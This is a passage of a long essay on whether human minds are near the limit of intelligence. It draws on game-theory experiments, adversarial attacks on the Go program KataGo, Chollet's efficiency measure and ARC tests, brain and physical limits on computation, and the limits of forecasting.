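They use an odd construction to prove that the wide part exists in Go. Each strategy in a large set has its own code number, and a table fixes which of any two strategies wins. The players use their early moves to signal their code numbers, each on one half of the board. Then they look up the result, and the player who is supposed to lose resigns. Half a Go board has room to signal about 1,000 bits, so there is a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in which each beats the one before and the first beats the last. Nobody would normally play like this, but the construction proves that the rules of Go allow enormous rock-paper-scissors cycles among weak players.

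The evidence that variety shrinks near the top comes from experiments. For most of the games, the researchers generated about 1,000 computer players by varying how far ahead a program searched and how it broke ties at random. Some of these players tried to lose. The researchers then found a mix of players that no other player could beat on average, and called the players in that mix the strongest group. They removed that group, found the next one the same way, and continued until no players were left. In all nine games that people play for fun, the groups were largest in the middle of the ranking and smaller towards both ends.

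Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists use more than players do, did not fit the spinning-top pattern. Each side secretly divides its troops among several battlefields, and the side with more troops on a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so good players have to keep mixing their choices, and the groups kept growing up to the highest level of skill. The spinning-top pattern therefore holds in many games but not all.

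The experiments also covered only a small part of each game. Go was played on tiny boards, such as 3 × 3, and even there the strongest group contained more than one strategy. Nearly all the computer players came from two standard search methods, so the experiments may have missed strategies that such methods would not produce.

If the model is right, strong players differ from each other in fewer ways that affect who wins than weaker players do. Two club players might have different openings, habits and blind spots, and any of these could decide a game. Two perfect players could still prefer different moves, but neither would gain an advantage over the other. The number of dimensions that matter would fall towards one as players approach the limit. This applies to the results of a single game. We can't assume that variety also shrinks when many tasks count, because Spearman found that scores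 on different mental tests correlate less strongly among able people.

A large difference in strength can make variety in playing style irrelevant long before anyone reaches the limit. Suppose a favourable clash of styles is worth 100 Elo points. A player rated 50 points below the opponent would then have an expected score of 57% instead of 43%, and would become the favourite. A player rated 500 points below would still have an expected score of only 9%, up from 5%.

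### The club player in the top tier

Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025) is about Mr. Humman, a chess player in a small American town who overlooks this. He believes that a player who has learned all the main ideas of chess reaches a "top tier", where everyone has different strengths and nobody is simply better. He puts himself in that tier.

When an International Master, Mr. Assi, visits the town, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of beating him. A young woman called Tessa points out that an International Master has a rating of at least 2400, so a 40% chance would require a rating of 2330, which Humman doesn't have. Assi beats Humman while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman concludes that Assi is faster, but he can't imagine how Assi's moves could be better than his own. He offers to form a team with Assi so that each can make up for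 the other's weaknesses.

Tessa accepts that a rating doesn't describe everything in a player's head. She suggests imagining an arrow at every position that might come up, showing which player would choose the better move and by how much. If nine out of ten arrows point towards the same player, a single number will predict the results well, even though the underlying skills are complicated. In the second half of the story, Humman makes the same argument about minds, saying that nothing can be smarter than a species with language and abstract thought. Tessa replies that he has no better reason to put humans at the top of intelligence than to put himself at the top of chess.

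Several readers objected in the comments. One said that Tessa had no right to call a move better, because a move that works against a cautious player may fail against an aggressive one. Working backwards from the end of the game answers part of this objection. Against an opponent who can play perfectly, whatever their style, a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one is worse than a move that keeps the draw. But if several moves keep the draw, the best choice can depend on the opponent.

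Another reader showed how much this can matter by imagining two programs that never make a losing mistake. One always picks the safe move most likely to confuse a person, so it beats people almost every time. The other offers a draw whenever the position is level, and otherwise steers towards simple positions where people are unlikely to go wrong. If chess is a draw, the second program would draw with nearly everyone, and its rating might never pass 1000. Both programs have reached the limit on not losing to a perfect opponent, but only the first is near the limit on beating people, so a claim that a mind has no headroom needs to specify the task.

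The reader who objected to Tessa's reasoning also cited Czarnecki and colleagues to explain Humman's mistake. In this reader's view, Humman is right that players differ in style and that some styles beat one another in a circle, but he puts the variety at the top, where there should be least of it. Another reader replied that Humman's main mistake is assuming he is near the top, when he is nowhere near it. This second reader expected style to matter more among champions, since tournaments match them against people with almost the same rating, and noted that different people are the best at slow and fast chess. The two points are compatible, because style may have smaller effects among champions, but the differences in strength between them are smaller too.

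Humman's offer to help Assi is also less absurd in some circumstances than the story suggests. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, recalls that long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people were still better than computers at some parts of chess, and a person and a computer together could beat either alone. A weaker partner can help if they are better at some parts of the task. That period has ended, and a person who overrules one of today's best programs will usually make its play worse.

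Some readers complained that hardly anyone holds Humman's views, which is surely true of his views about chess. Kelly asks whether humans might be the limit of intelligence, which is close to Humman's position, though Kelly expects machines to surpass us on many dimensions. The parable explains why a claim to be at the top needs more evidence than a failure to see anything higher. It can't show that there is as much room above us in general intelligence as there is in chess.

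### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Wang and colleagues looked for blind spots in KataGo by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it. This training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's had. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo far stronger than any person. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware.

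The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick by studying its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program nine handicap stones, though a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose.

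The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that Go becomes mostly transitive at high levels of skill. In the strictest version of the spinning-top model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so any cycle must lie within a single layer. KataGo would then belong in the same layer as amateurs, which contradicts its much higher rating.

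A less strict version of the model can still hold, because the model describes the average behaviour of groups. Czarnecki and colleagues had also warned that such circles might trouble learning programs more than people. A perfect player would never fall for the trick. One reasonable reading is that KataGo has very high average strength but is not near the tip of the top, because a player there shouldn't lose to such a weak opponent.

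Later defences have made the attack harder without stopping it. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training, and the original adversary soon almost stopped winning. After more training, it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They tested newer versions of KataGo with more training on ring positions, put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to answer them, and trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. In each case they then trained a new adversary:

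| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks use a version of the ring. People find the versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that has learned to handle one may still lose to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. A different adversary got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and won 91% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. These results are from 2024, and newer versions of KataGo may do better.

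KataGo is therefore far better than people on average but not in every situation, even within one game with simple rules. This supports Kelly's prediction that machines will keep some weaknesses that we lack. It is less reassuring for anyone facing such a machine, because ordinary good play still loses to KataGo. People had used the program for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. The adversary that found it trained on about a million games, using the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor.

 

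### How wide the human range is

Games also let us compare the range of human ability with the distance from the best human to the limit. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts human chess ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for a world champion. By the Elo formula, the beginner would be expected to score about one point in 100,000 games against the champion. If Regan's figure of 3600 for perfect play is roughly right, the champion is 800 points from the limit, and the human range is more than twice as wide as that gap. This comparison depends on the Elo scale, which measures the odds of winning rather than how much a player knows.

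AI Impacts was responding to Yudkowsky's argument that a dull person and Einstein are very close together on any scale that also includes mice. If so, AI should pass through the human range quickly. Chess programs instead took about forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. Programs can cover the last part of the range faster. Alexander notes that as of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional at Go in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

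These games may be a biased sample. A commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that we hold contests between people and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody organises such contests in arithmetic, where machines surpassed people almost at once.

Alexander considers several reasons why the human range might be so wide. AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations make some brains work less well than others, which would tell us little about how hard it is to improve the best brains. Brains may also be inefficient at chess because they evolved for other purposes. Alexander compares this to a child who has a powerful gaming computer but can run only Minecraft, and so has to build a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. If this is right, people may be much further from the limit in chess than in tasks that brains evolved to do, such as recognising faces. He doubts that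 this is the whole explanation, because in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers, and driving relies on abilities that evolution did shape.

### From games to open-ended tasks

Chess and Go are good evidence that people can study a subject seriously for centuries and still be far from the limit. A Go professional in 1990 could not have known from experience how much stronger play could be. Experts in other fields may be equally unable to tell how much room for improvement remains.

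The larger of the four games also have more headroom, but size alone doesn't create it. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from heaps, and a person who knows a short rule can play perfectly however large the heaps are. A task leaves room for better minds when it is large and no short rule covers it. For most open-ended tasks, we don't know whether such a rule exists, so we can't conclude from size alone that science or business has even more headroom than these games.

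Machines also have an advantage in games that they often lack elsewhere, because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can practise against itself. Wang and colleagues report that the version of KataGo they attacked was trained on about 57 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 15,000 years to match that. Nobody can test 57 million drugs on patients, so even if the limit in medicine is high, a machine might not approach it as quickly as programs did in Go.

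## Whether human minds are near the limit

In chess and Go, we can compare the best people with programs that beat them. For learning and reasoning in general, we have no program that is better than people at everything and no way to work out what perfect performance would be. So people who think humans are near the limit have to argue from what intelligence is, while their opponents mostly argue from how brains work and evolved.

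### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

The most precise argument that humans are near the limit comes from François Chollet. In a 2026 post he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder, which brings only marginal improvement once the ball is nearly round. The essayist Alex Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and takes it to mean that humans are already close to the bound. Chollet accepts that machines can have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of these from "externalized cognitive tools", such as calculators and notebooks.

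The ratio comes from an earlier paper. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Without the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

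Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts learning, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final tasks differ from the ones it practised. If two students with no knowledge of a related language such as Italian reach the same standard in Spanish, one after 300 hours and the other after 600, the first has the higher ratio. The ratio is close to what researchers call *sample efficiency*, which is high when a system needs little experience to learn a new skill.

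A game of twenty questions shows why such a ratio could have a maximum. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question halves the number that remain, so twenty questions can pick out one thing from 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. No player, however intelligent, can reliably do this in nineteen questions. A player who needs 25 questions has an efficiency of 20/25, or 80% of the maximum, and could save only five questions by playing perfectly.

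Some ratios have no maximum. Choi's intelligence density, for example, rises without limit for a method such as long multiplication. Chollet's ratio more plausibly has a maximum, because a learner can't extract more information from an example than the example contains. But Chollet hasn't proved this, and the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich notes in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that Chollet's paper contains no theorems about the measure.

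### How efficiently people learn

Even if the ratio has a maximum, people could be at 80% of it or at 0.8%. For most tasks nobody can calculate the maximum, because the ideal learner, AIXI, is impossible to compute. But some laboratory tasks are simple enough to compare people with the maximum exactly.

In experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another bag contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The experimenter then asks how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the odds are (7/3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 30 to 1. The probability is therefore 97%, but most people say between 70% and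 80%. A perfect reasoner who used only about a third of the evidence would answer 75%. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

These results may understate human efficiency. Some participants may have distrusted the artificial set-up, and in other problems people react too strongly to evidence. People also do much better at some tasks that resemble everyday perception. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together, and found that they combined the two kinds of evidence almost as well as a statistician could. People therefore seem to be closer to the limit on some tasks than on others.

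Current AI systems need far more experience than people do. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of *tokens* (words or parts of words), which is at least 50,000 times as much. *Hostages* (2026) gives figures of 100 million to a billion words for a person and about ten trillion for a model, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as much. Patel adds that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of moving around in the world.

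One objection to these comparisons is that evolution had already trained our brains for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so the genome has no room for everything a model learns. His figure for the genome is too high, since three billion letters at two bits each come to less than one gigabyte. Evolution could still have found a very good way to learn, which would take up far less space than all that knowledge.

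Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if we count all of this. That narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. Also, people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent, even though they receive much less of this information.

A third objection is that larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has more connections than any model. We can check how much size helps with the formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their language models in 2022:

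$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ is its parameter count and $D$ is the amount of training data. $E$ is the error that remains however large the model and the data become, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. If developers split their computing power between $N$ and $D in the best way, the middle term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Size alone therefore can't explain a gap of thousands, at least for models of this kind.

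These comparisons show that people learn language from much less data than today's models do. People could still be far from the best possible learner, because the models they outperform may be very far from it.

### What a cap on efficiency leaves open

Suppose Chollet is right and people are at 80% of the maximum efficiency. What a mind can do also depends on how much it has experienced and how fast it works. A crude formula is

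$$\text{capability} = \text{efficiency} \times \text{experience} \times \text{speed}.$$

The table measures efficiency as a share of the maximum, and experience and speed relative to a person:

| | Efficiency | Experience | Speed | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Perfectly efficient person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inefficient machine | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Machine as efficient as a person | 0.8 | 100,000 | 10 | 800,000 |

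Perfect efficiency would make a person only 1.25 times as capable. The inefficient machine learns 1/8,000 as much from each example as the person does, yet ends up 125 times as capable. This is possible because the bound on efficiency limits only one of the three terms.

The formula exaggerates the machine's lead, because skills usually improve more slowly as experience accumulates. If skill grew only with the square root of the product of efficiency and experience, the inefficient machine would be about 35 times as capable as the person. The machine would also lose its lead where experience is scarce. Under the original formula, it would be only 1/800 as capable as the person if it had no more experience. High efficiency matters most when there is little data to learn from, as in the first weeks of a new disease.

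A model in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) separates ability from speed in a similar way. A researcher chooses which hypothesis to test next. With probability $\beta$ they recognise the best productive one, and otherwise they choose at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ are productive. Their chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is

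$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r.$$

If $r$ is 0.05, a researcher with a $\beta$ of 0.8 succeeds 81% of the time and so needs only 1.23 times as many attempts as a perfect one. A researcher with a $\beta$ of 0.1 needs 6.9 times as many. The advantage can never exceed the ratio of the two values of $\beta$, so it can be large only if the weaker researcher's $\beta$ is small. The time each test takes is a separate term, so a researcher who chose no better but tested faster could still succeed sooner.

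Machines already surpass people despite learning inefficiently, because they learn on a huge scale. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, started with only the rules of Go and became much stronger than any human in three days. In that time it played about 4.9 million games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Patel makes the same point about office work. Training a person who had to read every public program before writing one would be absurd, but training a model that way can be profitable because the developer pays for the training once and then uses what the model learned in billions of conversations.

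### Chollet's own tests

Chollet designed his ARC tests to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't prepared for. Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge, so a good memory shouldn't help much.

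In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has since confirmed a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle. Chollet considers the test very basic. In a post reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), he says a system that passes has more than memorised skill, but that passing "says rather little" about how close it is to human intelligence.

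ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles of the same kind. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of its public puzzles with a program that has no neural network and costs less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural program, the two programs together scored 31.5% in a contest with restricted hardware. A modest ability to work out new rules evidently doesn't require huge amounts of data or computing power.

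ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. At its release even the top models scored below 1%, and Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose very rapidly, with ARC Prize reporting 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, but ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

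These results cast doubt on a claim by Togelius and his colleagues that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has never seen. They make the claim in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, which appeared before the September scores. The claim may still hold for large commercial games, which are much more complicated than ARC Prize's.

A high ARC score doesn't mean that a machine has a high ratio in Chollet's sense. His formula counts everything a system learned from, and a model that solves a new puzzle after three examples may have trained on trillions of tokens first. How the model came to learn quickly may not matter in practice, though. The tests also can't show how far people are from the limit, because people already get full marks.

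### Whether tools give people the same advantages

If Chollet is right about tools, machines' extra memory and speed may give them little advantage over people who have computers. One participant in an online discussion went further and argued, like the physicist David Deutsch, that humans are universal learners, so there is no higher kind of mind. He added that any concept we can't grasp is too big for our working memory, and that we can get around this with pen and paper or a laptop.

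Another participant asked whether this is true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90. If it is true of everyone, then someone with an IQ of 70 could discover quantum physics, given a laptop and eternal youth. If it is true of only some people, there must be a point at which a little more intelligence makes someone a universal learner. It seems more natural that people are universal to different degrees, but then another mind could be more universal than any human's. The first participant later accepted that a mind with a larger working memory and many simultaneous trains of thought might be hugely different from ours, though he still doubted that it could solve problems humans would never solve.

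Towell objects to Chollet's claim about tools. He says a notebook can store 500 measurements, but a person looking for relationships among them can still consider only a few at a time. He puts that limit at about seven, while many psychologists now put it at about four. There are 2.6 billion ways to choose four measurements out of 500, so a person who examined one group per second, without sleeping, would need about 80 years. Even then, they could miss a pattern that appears only when someone considers five measurements together.

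Towell is right about searching for patterns, but he goes too far in saying that such patterns are invisible to us. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its ten switches are up. Someone who knows the positions of only nine switches can't tell whether the lamp is on. But someone who knows the rule can check all ten one at a time, remembering only whether the number up so far is odd or even. A mind that can consider more things at once would have an advantage in discovering the rule, which is the hard part.

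His main example is AlphaFold, because a protein's shape depends on interactions among many of its parts. People had tried for decades to predict these shapes with computers without finding a general solution. Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold, so it is one of our tools. But then "tool" includes a system that does most of the thinking, and another AI could use it without waiting for a person to read the results. An adult who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a 100,000-word book. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that language models can take in several books in seconds.

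Narrow channels may also have benefits. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form abstract ideas because they can communicate only a little at a time. A machine that can take in everything at once might never need to simplify, and so might not learn to. Language models seem to pick up many human abstractions from human text, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether that is enough.

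### The constraints on brains

Brains have to work with slow components, little energy and a small working memory. The comparison with computers is inexact, but the differences are large:

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | At most about 120 metres per second | Close to the speed of light |
| Rate of basic events | About one per second in an average neuron, a few hundred in a fast one | Several billion per second in a processor |
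| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one powerful AI chip |
| Items it can consider at once | About four | Hundreds of thousands of words in a large language model |
| Passing on a skill | Months or years of teaching | Copying a file |

The signal speeds come from *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which adds that a brain's limited energy supply keeps most of its neurons quiet most of the time. If each step in a chain of neurons takes five milliseconds, a person who recognises a friend in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps. A processor running at three billion cycles per second completes 1.5 billion cycles in the same time. Brains compensate by working in parallel, with about 86 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion connections.

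A larger brain would have other problems. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman argues that as brains grow, wiring takes up a larger share of their volume and signals travel further, so the drawbacks of adding neurons eventually outweigh the benefits. An adult's brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a five-year-old's uses about two-thirds. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig used trade-offs like these to explain why evolution hasn't made us smarter. They noted that attention-enhancing drugs can help people who concentrate poorly but make others perform worse.

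If they are right, it would be hard to make people much smarter by adjusting the brains they have. This is real support for the idea that humans are near a limit, but the limit applies to brains that have to be small enough for childbirth and run on food. A data centre can be much larger than a brain, and its owner can add more power.

### Whether the first builders of a civilisation would be the best possible

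In 2017 Chollet argued that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, so a machine with a superhuman brain wouldn't either. Yudkowsky responded that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the differences between people are too small to show what is possible. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times bigger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and it couldn't have contained complicated machinery that others lacked. If a new mental ability required ten genes, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Evolution could hardly favour the combination, because children would rarely inherit it whole. Complicated abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mostly in small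 ways.

Yudkowsky also proposed testing any argument that superhuman intelligence is impossible by checking whether it would also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean no animal could. Many of Chollet's arguments fail this test. For example, he said that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, but human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and still seem able to coordinate their parts.

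Much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from culture, which weakens the comparison. A person raised without culture wouldn't build a rocket either. But culture requires brains that can sustain it, and if a modest difference in brains was enough to start it, modest differences in ability can have enormous effects. Culture is also an inefficient way to combine minds. Yudkowsky mentions a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online and had four strong players to guide them.

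Bostrom adds an evolutionary argument in *Superintelligence*. Human ancestors became smarter in small steps over millions of years. Once some were smart enough to build a civilisation, they did so almost instantly by evolutionary standards. We should therefore expect to be close to the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, just as the first animals to crawl onto land were probably bad at walking.

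The argument is good evidence that evolution did not stop at a special point when it reached us. It is weaker evidence about how much higher a mind could go, since the minimum and the maximum could be close together. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, and later aircraft have crossed oceans. But the first good wheel was already round, which left little room for later wheels to be rounder. People disagree about which of these intelligence resembles, and Chollet, in comparing it to a ball, is in effect betting that it resembles the wheel.

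The timing also doesn't fit the argument perfectly. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or built a city, perhaps because the climate was too unstable. But that delay is short compared with the millions of years over which brains grew, so it weakens the argument only a little.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, especially if we count large groups of AI systems working together. Their main argument is that computers have advantages over brains, and that these advantages keep growing as hardware improves while brains stay the same size.

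### Physical limits on computation

Physics also limits computers, but the limits are very far away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

$$E = k\,T \ln 2.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so 20 watts could power nearly 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures per second.

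To compare this with a brain, we need to know how much a brain computes, and nobody knows. Brains don't do arithmetic the way computers do, and the answer depends on how much of each neuron's detail we count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses an estimate by Joe Carlsmith of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If each operation erases 100 bits, a 20-watt computer at Landauer's limit could do about 700 to 70,000 times as many operations per second as a brain. A computer can use even less energy per operation by running colder or by avoiding erasure.

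*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the Landauer limit of its model, and concludes that evolution has almost exhausted the possible gains in energy efficiency. But a limit of 2.37 watts implies that the brain erases about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per second. Even with 10<sup>15</sup> connections, each one would have to erase 800,000 bits per second, although the average neuron fires only about once in that time. The conclusion depends almost entirely on this assumed rate of erasure. Even if the brain were that close to the limit, a mind with more power or more material could still do more than a brain.

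The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most extreme limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change from one distinct state to another. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass ($E = mc^2$), it could perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. That is more than 10<sup>33</sup> times the highest estimate for the brain. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and it would be about as hot as a nuclear explosion.

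We can't infer from these figures that a mind could be 10<sup>33</sup> times as capable as a person, because on some problems results improve much more slowly than computing speed. If a planner has ten options at each step and examines every possible plan, each additional step multiplies the work by ten. A computer 10<sup>33</sup> times as fast could therefore look only 33 steps further ahead in the same time.

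A better method can greatly reduce the computation a problem requires. A person looking for a name in an unsorted list of a million may have to check every entry. If the list is alphabetical, they can open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about twenty steps. For a list of 10<sup>30</sup> names, this would take about a hundred steps, while a computer that checked every entry at a billion billion per second would need about 30,000 years. Genewein and colleagues report that better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in AI by a factor of about three each year over the past decade. Over ten years, that is a factor of almost 60,000, not counting improvements in hardware.

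We therefore can't infer a machine's ability from the number of operations it can perform, or the limit on an ability from a limit on operations. Genewein and colleagues likewise say it is hard to predict from their list of physical and mathematical limits whether a superintelligence could stop ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

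## Where the world limits what more intelligence can achieve

No mind can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run. Some limits on performance come from the task itself, and they apply to a superintelligence as much as to a person.

### Noise, missing information and chaos

Forecasting is a good place to study such limits because researchers can score it. They often use the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. In the version that runs from 0 to 2, a perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

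Suppose that an event will happen with probability $p$, given everything anyone could know in advance, and that a forecaster gives it a probability of $f$. The forecaster's expected score is

$$2p(1-p) + 2(f-p)^2.$$

The first term comes from noise in the world and is the same for every forecaster, while the second comes from the forecaster's error. If $p$ is 70%, a person who says 60% can expect to score 0.44, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.42. Nearly all of the person's score comes from noise, so perfect judgment would improve it by less than 5%.

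More information can reduce the noise too. A bystander can't predict a coin toss, but someone with a high-speed camera and a good physical model often could. Similarly, a nurse with a cheap test can find a patient's blood type, which even a brilliant doctor can't work out just by thinking. How much a smarter mind could improve on a task therefore depends partly on what it can measure.

In a *chaotic* system, even much better measurements help surprisingly little, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error starts at $e_0$ and doubles every $T$ days, it reaches the largest tolerable error, $e_{\max}$, after

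$$t = T \log_2 \frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

days. A measurement a thousand times as precise divides $e_0$ by 1,000. Since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, this adds only about ten doubling times to the forecast. A measurement a million times as precise adds about 20.

The weather behaves roughly like this. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful for about ten days, and that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would extend this by up to five days. That corresponds to errors doubling about every day and a half. They also concluded that forecasts probably have an absolute limit that even nearly perfect measurements and models wouldn't remove. If so, the formula overstates how much very precise measurements would extend forecasts.

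A mind that can't predict a process may still be able to control it or its effects. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann was too optimistic about the weather, but a farmer who can't forecast a frost three weeks ahead can still protect crops with a heated greenhouse.

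### Whether people are near the limits of prediction

Some writers, including Neil Lawrence, have argued that beyond a certain point extra intelligence brings little benefit because the world is too unpredictable. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) accepts that the limits are real but says this doesn't mean people are close to them. He cites research on human experts as evidence.

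The psychologist James Shanteau compared experts who perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, with experts who perform badly, including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Much of the difference comes from feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same sort of problem every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. Experts who do badly because they get little feedback may be performing far below what their task allows, since a mind with better records or more practice could learn what they couldn't.

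Other tasks offer little to learn. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only where there are stable connections between clues and outcomes. They thought there were practically no such connections for predicting the prices of individual stocks or long-term political events. Sotala replies that whether there are connections to learn from depends partly on who is looking for them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere, even though the atmosphere was just as orderly before.

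His main evidence about headroom comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a new North Korean missile launch before a certain date. At the end of the first year, the best of them, the *superforecasters*, had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead. (A 2015 study, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes it, found that they could tell what would happen 300 days ahead as well as others could at 60.)

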